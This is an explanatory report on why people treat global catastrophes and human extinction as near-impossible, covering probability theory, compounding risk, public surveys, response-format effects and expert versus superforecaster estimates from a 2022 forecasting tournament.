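# Why people treat possible catastrophes as near-impossible, and what that means for long-run planning

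## What it means to call a catastrophe possible but very unlikely

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or severely disrupts the systems most people depend on, such as food, power and government. The usual examples are a large asteroid impact, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen and a nuclear war. Few people deny that these could happen, but many talk, vote and plan as if they will not. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have tried to explain why and to work out when this is a mistake. In some surveys, however, people put the chance quite high and still rank the risk low.

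ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that "global catastrophic risk" lacks a single crisp definition. In 2022, Congress defined it in the U.S. Code as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. This definition does not specify how many deaths would count. Researchers who want numerical estimates have to choose a threshold, so two estimates of "catastrophe" may concern events of quite different sizes.

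Human extinction, the death of all humans, is a much narrower idea than global catastrophe. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which makes it a global catastrophe by most definitions, but it came nowhere near ending the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that an extinction event would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. They doubt that even a nuclear war would do this directly. The U.S. Code uses a third term, "existential risk", for extinction alone, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's commonly used definition also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery. An estimate of existential risk may therefore include outcomes other than extinction.

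### Why a one-off event can have a probability

"Very unlikely" is of little use without a number. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), recalls that in 1961 American military chiefs gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. In the report that reached President Kennedy, this became "a fair chance", and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed. Catastrophes leave even more room for misunderstanding, because "very unlikely" may mean one in twenty to one person and one in a million to another, a 50,000-fold difference.

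On the frequency account, the probability of an outcome is the proportion of cases in which it occurs, so we can find probabilities for coin tosses and car accidents by counting. This doesn't work when there is only one case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whether or not it is fair. Human extinction is an extreme example, since its frequency in human history is zero and would remain zero until it happened. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that single cases have no probability, and wrote that even one person's probability of death "has no meaning at all for us". On this view, the question of how likely a nuclear war is this century has no sensible answer.

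Estimates of unprecedented catastrophes mostly rest on a different idea, subjective probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event. The classic way to measure it is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 5 cents, their probability for the event is 5%. This definition is awkward for the end of the world, because the winner could not enjoy the payout. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

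Subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next disaster to kill a million people is a war, and someone values it at 30 cents. They value a similar ticket on a pandemic at 40 cents, but a ticket that pays $1 in either case at only 60 cents. A trader can buy the combined ticket from this person for 60 cents and sell them the two separate tickets for a total of 70 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the trader keeps 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person can avoid it only if their probabilities obey the ordinary rules of addition.

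Consistency is a weak test, though, because a set of probabilities can be consistent and badly wrong. A stronger test is to compare forecasts with what happened. Spiegelhalter observes that no instrument can measure whether tomorrow's chance of rain was "really" 70%, but one can collect all the days on which a forecaster said 70% and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, so someone who makes them can only build up a record on other questions. Spiegelhalter takes his title from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, replies that de Finetti rejected only the idea of probability as an objective property of the world. Either way, people can still state probabilities for single events and argue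 about whether they are reasonable.

Some subjectivists add a further rule, called regularity, that anything possible must get a probability above zero. Not all philosophers accept this rule, though even a probability of one in a trillion would satisfy it. Under regularity, it is inconsistent to believe that a disaster could happen and that its chance is zero, as people commonly say. Whether it can still be sensible to act as if the chance were zero is a separate question.

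### What a small yearly chance becomes over time

A probability means little without a period attached. If an event has a probability p of happening in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the chance that it happens at least once is about 26%.

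| Chance in one year | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

When the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of years is small, the product is close to the chance of at least one disaster over the whole period. When the product is larger, it overstates that chance. For example, a 1% yearly chance over a hundred years multiplies to 100%, but disaster is not certain. The product is too high because multiplication counts a century with two disasters twice.

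How large a risk looks depends on the period over which it is measured. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year is easy to leave out of any single year's budget, but it has about a one in four chance of happening within 30 years. The U.S. Code sets that 30-year period for the federal government's reports on global catastrophic risk, which must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median answer of the American respondents was a 5% chance of extinction over the next hundred years. That is about one in 2,000 a year, which many people would find negligible, although they would find 5% over a century alarming.

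All of this assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that the years are independent, meaning that what happens in one year does not change the chance in the next. The results depend quite a bit on both assumptions. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and then shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year, perhaps because governments slowly get better at prevention, the total chance over a century is about 18% rather than 63%.

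Independence fails in a less obvious way when nobody knows the true rate. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance is 2% and that it is zero. Their probability for the coming year is 1%, as in the top row of the table. For the century it is only 43%, because they think it 50% likely that the event cannot happen. Each year without the event should also make them slightly more confident that the chance is zero. This example fits unprecedented hazards better than a calculation with a known, fixed rate does, so long-run figures built from a single yearly number deserve some caution.

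### Expected loss

How much a small probability should worry anyone depends on how much harm the event would do. The simplest way to combine probability and harm is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. The same calculation works for benefits. In an example from Coleman and colleagues, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives saves 100 lives in expectation, so it is better than saving one life for certain.

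Probability alone can mislead about how much attention a risk deserves. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a person who faces a one-in-500,000 risk of death may do best to ignore it, but that a regulator should give it considerable attention if 200 million people face it. The expected toll is then 400 deaths. If the risk is yearly and strikes people separately, officials will see roughly 400 deaths every year and can check whether their precautions are working.

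The same 200 million people could instead face a one in 500,000 yearly chance of a single event that kills them all. The expected loss is still 400 deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody dies, and the chance of seeing even one such event in a century is about one in 5,000. There will be no body count to prompt action or to show afterwards that it was worth the money. Global catastrophes resemble this second version. A one in a million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people in the world amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, not counting the generations who would never be born. Moral theories differ sharply on whether to count them, and the answer can change the size of the harm enormously.

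An unlikely risk may still be serious, but a large expected loss is not enough to make it the first priority. The decision depends on how much of the loss a given effort would remove. Halving a risk with an expected loss of 400 lives saves 200, while cutting a risk with an expected loss of 10,000 by 1% saves only 100. Some reasonable decision rules also do more than maximise expected value, for example by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as a benchmark for judging priorities, but do not assume that ordinary people reason that way.

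### Stated numbers, behaviour and priority

People who are said to treat catastrophe as near-impossible may be doing several things. They may give a very low number when asked, which is their stated probability. They may act as if the number were zero, whatever they say, which this report calls dismissal. Or they may think that other problems should come first.

People can state one probability for a catastrophe and act as if it were lower. Suppose a homeowner on a flood plain says that a flood has a 1% chance each year of destroying her $200,000 house, which makes her expected loss $2,000 a year. An insurer offers her full cover for $1,500 a year, and she declines. If she cared only about the odds and the money, she would be acting as if the chance were below 0.75%, the level at which the premium equals the expected loss. Her implied probability is the one that would make sense of what she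 does. This refusal shows only that it is below 0.75%, which is far from showing that it is zero. If she also turned down cover at $50, her implied probability would be below 0.025%, and she would start to look as if she were dismissing the risk.

Even then the inference is shaky. She might be short of cash, distrust the insurer or expect the government to pay for repairs. A choice reflects what a person wants as well as what they expect, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who helped found the subjective theory in the 1920s, compared the general difficulty of inferring beliefs from bets to "separating two different co-operating forces".

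Dismissal means treating a real risk as nonexistent, whether or not emotion is involved. It is easy to confuse with what Sunstein calls probability neglect, in which strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Probability neglect usually leads people to overreact, though Sunstein also applies the term to people who treat a real risk as nonexistent.

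Giving extinction a low priority is different from thinking it unlikely, and Coleman and colleagues measured the two separately. They asked people how likely extinction is, how likely it would have to be to become the highest priority of governments and society, and, in one survey, where it ranks among eight social issues. Someone who answers 5% to the first question and 30% to the second, and ranks healthcare first, may be neither dismissing the risk nor indifferent to it. In a survey for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 143 of 183 American participants called human extinction bad, and most felt strongly that it needs to be prevented. Coleman and colleagues suggest several other reasons for a low ranking. People may care more about relieving present suffering, believe that society can reduce the risk only slightly, or doubt that anyone can tell which measures would work. Some may think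 extinction will eventually happen whatever anyone does.

The evidence differs across these questions. Surveys and forecasting tournaments record the probabilities people state but provide little evidence of how they act. Insurance sales, laboratory choices and disaster budgets are evidence of behaviour, but they are ambiguous in the same ways as the homeowner's case. Questions about priorities are informative mainly when they force a trade-off, because respondents can otherwise agree that preventing extinction is important without giving anything up.

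## What the public says about the chance of catastrophe

In the most direct surveys about human extinction, the typical American answer is about a one in twenty chance in the next hundred years. Most people would presumably give much lower numbers if they thought of catastrophe as near-impossible. But the answers are unstable. When researchers questioned one group of college graduates a second time, in a different format, the typical answer fell from one in twenty to one in 15 million.

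### Estimates of extinction in the United States and China

Coleman and colleagues ran five online studies between July 2022 and March 2024, four with Americans and one with people in China. Three were surveys and two were experiments. The table gives the median answers to their two questions about likelihood. For the experiments, the medians come from the control groups, who answered without doing an exercise first.

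| Date and country | Participants | Estimated chance of extinction | Chance required for top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022, US | 185 | 5% | 30% |
| January 2023, US (experiment) | 1,000 | – | 20% |
| February 2023, China | 143 | 15% | 40% |
| March 2023, US (experiment) | 568 | 12% | 22% |
| March 2024, US | 251 | 5% | – |

In each of the three surveys, about three-quarters of participants put the chance at 1% or more, so at most about a quarter gave a number that could count as near-impossible. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, reasoning that collectivistic societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese median was higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The samples were small, came from different recruitment platforms and were not representative of either country.

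The averages were much higher than the medians, at 20% in the first American survey and 22.5% in China, because a minority gave very large numbers. People tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, according to research cited in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. Part of the reason is that the scale stops at zero. Someone who would say 0.1% after careful thought can err upwards by 50 points but downwards by only a tenth of a point, so careless answers pull the average up. They affect the median less, but can still raise it.

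The wording probably matters too. The 2024 question mentioned no cause of extinction, and the median answer was 5%. The March 2023 question gave nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, and the control group's median was 12%. The examples may have made extinction easier to imagine, but nobody has tested this directly.

Coleman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants named a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. The rest may still have seen some chance of extinction within the century. A person who puts that chance at 5% expects humanity to survive the century, and would naturally name a later date if asked when extinction will happen. A survey that asks only what people expect will therefore make them look more dismissive than one that asks for a probability.

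Participants seemed to care about human extinction and to think that people could make it less likely. About two-thirds in each survey called extinction within the next century bad, and fewer than one in ten called it good. In the first American survey, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. People were less sure about large reductions, but two-thirds of those in the March 2023 experiment leaned towards thinking that society could reduce the risk meaningfully this century. In 2024, participants rated governments as the most able to help and ordinary citizens as the least able, which may be one reason people who take the risk seriously do nothing about it themselves.

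### How likely extinction would have to be

In the July 2022 survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction and said how high it would have to be for reducing it to be the top priority. The second number was higher for 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese participants, so by their own numbers it should not have been the top priority. But 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". At least 34% of the Americans must therefore have contradicted themselves, which means that at least one of their answers can't have been a settled view.

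The median participant in the same survey thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and that it should spend 11%. Support for spending that much suggests that people don't dismiss the danger, although few participants had probably considered what other spending would have to be cut.

Priorities looked different when people in the 2024 survey had to rank eight social issues. Extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transportation and car crashes. But people were divided. The ranks they gave extinction were more spread out than if every rank from first to eighth had been equally common, so a fair number of people must have put it at or near the top, and others at or near the bottom.

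If priorities follow from probabilities, changing one should change the other. Coleman and colleagues tried this in their two experiments. In January 2023, half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth. The comparison was meant to bring out how much larger the second loss is, and it did lower the required chance of extinction, from a median of 20% in the control group to 9.5%. (Someone who went only by expected deaths would have set the figure for humanity about 8,000 times lower than the figure for the city.)

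Participants next rated their preference between reducing extinction risk and addressing each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring reducing extinction risk). The control group averaged 0.54 and the other group 0.64. That difference could easily be due to chance, though with 1,000 participants the study would probably have detected a shift much larger than a quarter of a point. Priorities therefore barely changed, even though people had halved their threshold for giving extinction risk top priority.

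In the second experiment, in March 2023, some participants took a 10 to 15 minute course in calculating expected value. One exercise concerned an unlikely volcanic eruption that would kill thousands unless people prepared for it. Most participants learned the method, with 85% solving at least two of three practice problems. When they then had to apply it to extinction, their required chance hardly differed from the control group's, at 20% against 22%, and the average priority scores were within a hundredth of a point of each other. But their estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% against the control group's 12%. The exercises may have made people more careful with numbers, or the examples of unlikely disasters may have brought smaller numbers to mind.

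Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, so that beliefs about likelihood have little influence on them. That is plausible, but participants may also have changed their answers without changing their beliefs about extinction. A person who has just set a threshold for one city may give a lower one for the whole world to look consistent. If that is what happened, there was no reason to expect their priorities to change.

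Stated priorities did differ between the two studies. The control groups rated the same five issues on the same scale, but one averaged 0.54, leaning towards extinction risk, and the other averaged −0.68, leaning towards current issues. The studies had different participants and asked the questions in a different order. Whatever the reason, the gap between the studies was far larger than any effect of the exercises. Any single figure for how much the public cares about extinction is best quoted with the exact question.

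### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A survey that accompanied a forecasting tournament raises more serious doubts about the 5% figure. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its report on the results, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The participants were specialists in possible catastrophes and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from outside the tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' figure and the specialists'.

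The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described a follow-up in an interview for Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers went back to the same people and gave them about ten examples of events with known probabilities. For example, a coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has about a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has about a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. The researchers then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million.

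The first estimate of the chance of extinction, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. In a world of eight billion people, the first implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. A government would treat extinction as an emergency if it believed the first estimate, but might reasonably spend the money on road safety instead if it believed the second.

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show whether percentages inflated people's answers or the examples lowered them.

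| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | not tried |
| With examples of rare events | not tried | 1 in 15 million |

Each change could have had a large effect by itself. People tend to give percentages as whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without meaning anything as precise as one in a hundred. In the "1 in X" format, whole numbers can express much smaller chances, and people mostly see it used for remote ones such as winning a lottery. The examples may have taught participants what small probabilities look like, or they may have acted as anchors, numbers that shift people's answers towards them whether or not they are relevant. Participants were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Even the two missing cells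 would not rule that out. The study would also have needed a group that answered twice in the same format.

In one variation, Karger's team removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, and several participants then chose the lowest number that remained. These participants, at least, seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you have mentioned". They may really believe that extinction is extremely unlikely, but the exact number they gave came from the researchers' list.

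Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning deaths, she reasoned that deaths from stings are probably more common and changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. But she knew enough about both causes of death to compare them. It is much less clear what anyone can learn about human extinction from the frequency of deaths by lightning.

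Karger suspects that most people have little feel for the difference between 1%, one in 10,000 and one in a million, because few events in daily life are that rare. He recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI. When asked whether that meant she saw no chance of AI causing human extinction, she answered, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." That figure is consistent with an optimistic attitude, since it is well below even odds, but it is higher than the typical specialist's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

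So neither 5% nor one in 15 million is strong evidence of what the public really believes. Many participants probably thought extinction was possible but unlikely, had no number in mind until they were asked, and then gave one that seemed low in the format they were shown. When Rodriguez and Karger spoke in 2024, Karger's institute had not yet repeated the exercise with specialists or superforecasters, so nobody knew how much the format affected those groups' estimates.

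### What an answer of 0% means

Someone who answers 0% may believe the event cannot happen, or may be rounding down from a small number, as many people would on a form that seems to expect whole percentages. The difference matters because an answer of 0% looks like the clearest evidence that someone dismisses the risk.

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, tried to tell the two apart by asking people about swine flu, the H1N1 influenza that caused a pandemic in 2009. Participants estimated their chance of catching it, and of dying if they did, by marking a point on a line from 0% to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% then got a second question with more options inside that range.

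Fewer people answered 0% after the second step, so some of the original zeros had been small numbers rounded down. More importantly, the revised answers predicted participants' attitudes and reported behaviour better than the first answers had. If people had picked arbitrarily among the new options, the predictions should not have improved. People can therefore hold distinct views about chances below 1% that an ordinary percentage scale doesn't capture.

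People probably had firmer views about swine flu than they have about extinction, because it threatened them individually, it was in the news, and some of their acquaintances may have caught it. Still, the result is a reason to be careful in interpreting the answers below 1% that a quarter of participants gave in the extinction surveys. A one in 500 chance of extinction over a century is a serious risk, while one in 15 million is close to what most people mean by impossible, but both may appear as 0% on a percentage scale.

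### How bad people think extinction would be

People might also give extinction a low priority because they see it as little worse than other enormous disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested testing this by comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst, but people can disagree about which difference is greater. Someone who counts deaths would pick the difference between the first two outcomes, while someone who cares most about the loss of all future generations would pick the difference between the last two, because survivors could rebuild. Parfit thought the second difference was greater and expected most people to pick the first.

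Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a middle outcome in which 80% of the world's population dies. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the larger one. The figure was 19% among Americans and 37% among Oxford students. Other participants saw altered versions of the question.

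| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very good, long future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

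The zebra and sterility versions were designed to make immediate deaths influence people's answers less. In both, more people saw extinction as uniquely bad, though the sterility result among Americans could be due to chance. The reminder had a larger effect, although it gave participants no facts they could not have worked out themselves. This suggests that many people care about the long-term future but don't think of it unless prompted. The promise of a wonderful future had the largest effect, but that result is the hardest to interpret because participants had to assume a future much better than most of them probably expect.

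Schubert and colleagues also surveyed a small group of people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 judged extinction to be uniquely bad, even without a reminder. Answers to the question therefore seem to reflect a view that is linked to people's priorities outside the survey, though the result can't show whether they held that view before they took up the cause.

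Neglect of future generations could explain some of the low priority that people give extinction, but I doubt it explains most of it.

A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is an enormous expected loss even for someone who gives no weight to people who don't yet exist. In another part of the same research, American participants who were not reminded about the future leaned towards saying that work on extinction risk deserves funding ahead of education, healthcare and social security. That is nearly the reverse of the ranking Coleman and colleagues found in 2024, which again suggests that the way researchers pose the trade-off strongly affects people's answers.

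### Dividing money between several threats

Even people who know the right probabilities may not know how to use them. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) gave participants all the numbers and asked them to divide a budget between three threats to humanity's survival.

Humanity has to survive every threat, so if the threats are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, which gives it a 1.6% chance of surviving both. A project that raised the 4% to 9% would improve the overall chance more than one that raised the 40% to 80%, even though the gain is five percentage points rather than forty. The first project would multiply the overall chance by 2.25, to 3.6%, while the second would double it,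 to 3.2%.

The same reasoning leads to a general rule. For each threat i, let sᵢ be the chance of surviving it with no extra spending, aᵢ the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and vᵢ the share of the budget it receives. The aim is to maximise the product of the terms sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. Elga and colleagues call the ratio cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ the "complacency" of a threat. Each term can then be written as aᵢ(cᵢ + vᵢ), and since the aᵢ are fixed, the task is to maximise the product of the terms cᵢ + vᵢ. For a fixed total, a product is largest when its factors are as equal as possible. The money should therefore go first to the threat with the lowest complacency, until its cᵢ + vᵢ matches the next lowest, then to both together, and so on until it runs out. If k threats receive money, and c̄ is their average complacency, each of them gets

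vᵢ = 1/k + (c̄ − cᵢ).

Suppose a budget of $100 million is available for three threats with survival chances of 30%, 45% and 80%. Spending it all on one threat would add 30 percentage points to the first, 30 to the second or 10 to the third. Their complacencies are 1, 1.5 and 8. Under the rule, the first threat gets $75 million, the second gets $25 million and the third gets nothing. This raises the overall chance of survival from 10.8% to about 22%, while an equal three-way split would raise it to only about 18%.

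In the first experiment, 783 Americans each worked through six problems of this kind. They spread the money too evenly. On a measure from 0 (all the money to one threat) to 1.10 (an equal split), their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. They tended to give more to threats on which money would achieve more, but they paid much less attention than they should have to how low the chance of survival already was.

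Elga and colleagues then tried to make the problem easier. They described the projects to 797 new participants in terms of survival rather than disaster, and told another 492 how many times higher each chance of survival would be with the full budget. Neither change improved the allocations. The second seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

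These results apply mainly to a world in grave danger. The problems used survival chances from 1% to 99%, and the fact that these chances multiply matters most when some of them are low. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving one threat and a 99% chance of surviving another, adding one point to the first gives an overall chance of 95.04%, and adding it to the second gives 95%. A planner who bought the largest reduction in risk per dollar would therefore do almost as well as possible. People who accept the public's 5% estimate can largely ignore this mistake, unlike those who think disaster is more likely than not.

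Participants who spread money evenly may also have been following a habit that is usually sensible. The first million dollars spent on a neglected threat usually achieves more than the hundredth million, which is a good reason to fund several projects at once. The habit did not apply in the experiments because they assumed that every extra dollar buys the same improvement, which Elga and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

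### War and pandemics in the 2026 United Nations survey

People may think differently about extinction than about disasters they have lived through or can see coming. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 "stakeholders" in 155 countries about 28 global risks for its 2026 Global Risk Report. Respondents rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk. Concern about AI and other new technologies rose sharply, and 36% expected a large-scale war within a year.

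The 36% is the share of respondents who said they expected a war, not an estimate of its probability. If every respondent had put the chance of war at 40%, it is possible that none would have said they expected one. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat catastrophe as near-impossible, at least for war.

The perceived importance of new pandemics and of biorisks, which are dangers from harmful biological agents, fell more than that of any other risk. An earlier edition of the *UN Global Risk Report* had listed both among its "global vulnerabilities" and warned that the world was not sufficiently prepared. The fall came six years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Fading memory is an obvious explanation, but respondents may instead have thought another pandemic just as probable as before and found war or AI more urgent. Because the respondents are not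 a random sample of the world's public, a change between editions may also partly reflect who took part.

### Levels and comparisons

Surveys are a poor guide to the absolute probability that the public assigns to catastrophe, because the answers depend on the response format. Most people put the chance of extinction well above near-impossible when they answer in percentages, but when they answer in a "1 in X" format with examples, the median is about as close to impossible as anyone could express. Responses from the same 912 graduates can therefore be used to argue either that the public dismisses extinction or that it exaggerates the risk.

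People's comparisons between risks seem to depend less on the question format than their probability estimates do. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median for extinction caused by AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from any cause. In the second format it was half, although both medians were smaller by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Two pairs of medians are limited evidence, so the pattern needs a proper test. If it holds, researchers could learn more by asking people whether an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war is more likely than by asking for the probability of either.

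Even a stable answer may be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the educated public was clearly less accurate than the tournament's specialists and superforecasters on questions that events had settled by mid-2025. Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction this way, but they can test which question formats produce accurate answers about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a project led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was doing this, and that some formats had produced more accurate answers than others among the first few hundred participants. It would be hard to trust a format for rarer events if it failed this test, though passing wouldn't guarantee that it works for extinction.

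## What experts and skilled forecasters say, and how far they can be checked

Experts' and skilled forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk might be steadier than the public's, because most experts had a view of the probability before anyone surveyed them and skilled forecasters are used to putting numbers on uncertain events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, neither group treated catastrophe as near-impossible, but the typical expert put the chance of human extinction six times as high as the typical skilled forecaster did. Four months of argument did little to close the gap, and the usual ways of scoring forecasts can't show which group is closer to the truth.

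### How the tournament worked

Of the tournament's 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The superforecasters had built their records mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within a year or two. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

Karger described the four stages in his interview for Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed and revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

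Every participant estimated the chance of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000. The organisers feared that debating the equivalent questions about pathogens could lead participants to dangerous ideas, so they asked those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament instead.

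Participants could earn money for accuracy on questions that events would settle by 2024 or 2030. A small payment for being right about 2100 would motivate nobody, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment by Karger's team, 1,500 members of the public answered questions about the near future. Those paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But on distant events, a participant who thinks everyone else is wrong earns more by predicting the others' answers than by giving the answer they believe. The tournament's main long-run figures are participants' own estimates, for which they received no accuracy payment.

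### What the two groups said

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. The expert figure for a particular cause comes from specialists in that cause.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |
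| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

Even the superforecasters' estimate of 9% implies a serious risk, about one in 800 a year. Their median estimates for catastrophe were 1.8% from pathogens and 0.05% from non-human causes.

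Some of the expert figures come from very few people. About 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists answered, and only seven biological specialists completed the final survey, according to Bridget Williams's summary of the biological forecasts. A few more answers could greatly shrink or widen the 84-fold gap on pathogens.

Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same figure for asteroids and similar non-human hazards, where there is a long physical record to work from. This counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities and give higher numbers for everything. The two groups disagreed about risks where people have to rely more on judgement.

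The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but the medians suggest that the groups differed more over whether one would lead to extinction. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' medians imply about 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

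The rows for separate causes don't add up to the total. The superforecasters' four figures for extinction come to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for all causes together. Some of the difference may come from causes missing from the table, but medians need not add up even when the list is complete, so the rows shouldn't be read as a breakdown of the total.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Yet Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. After the tournament, when the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. They may have thought AI risk was smaller but more neglected.

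Participants last updated these estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and some have probably changed their minds about AI since then. The institute has since set up other panels on AI progress and on biological risks from language models, which are a better guide to current opinion on those subjects.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

Forecasts of extinction from AI changed the most. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap about halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Some of the change may reflect who dropped out rather than persuasion, because 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

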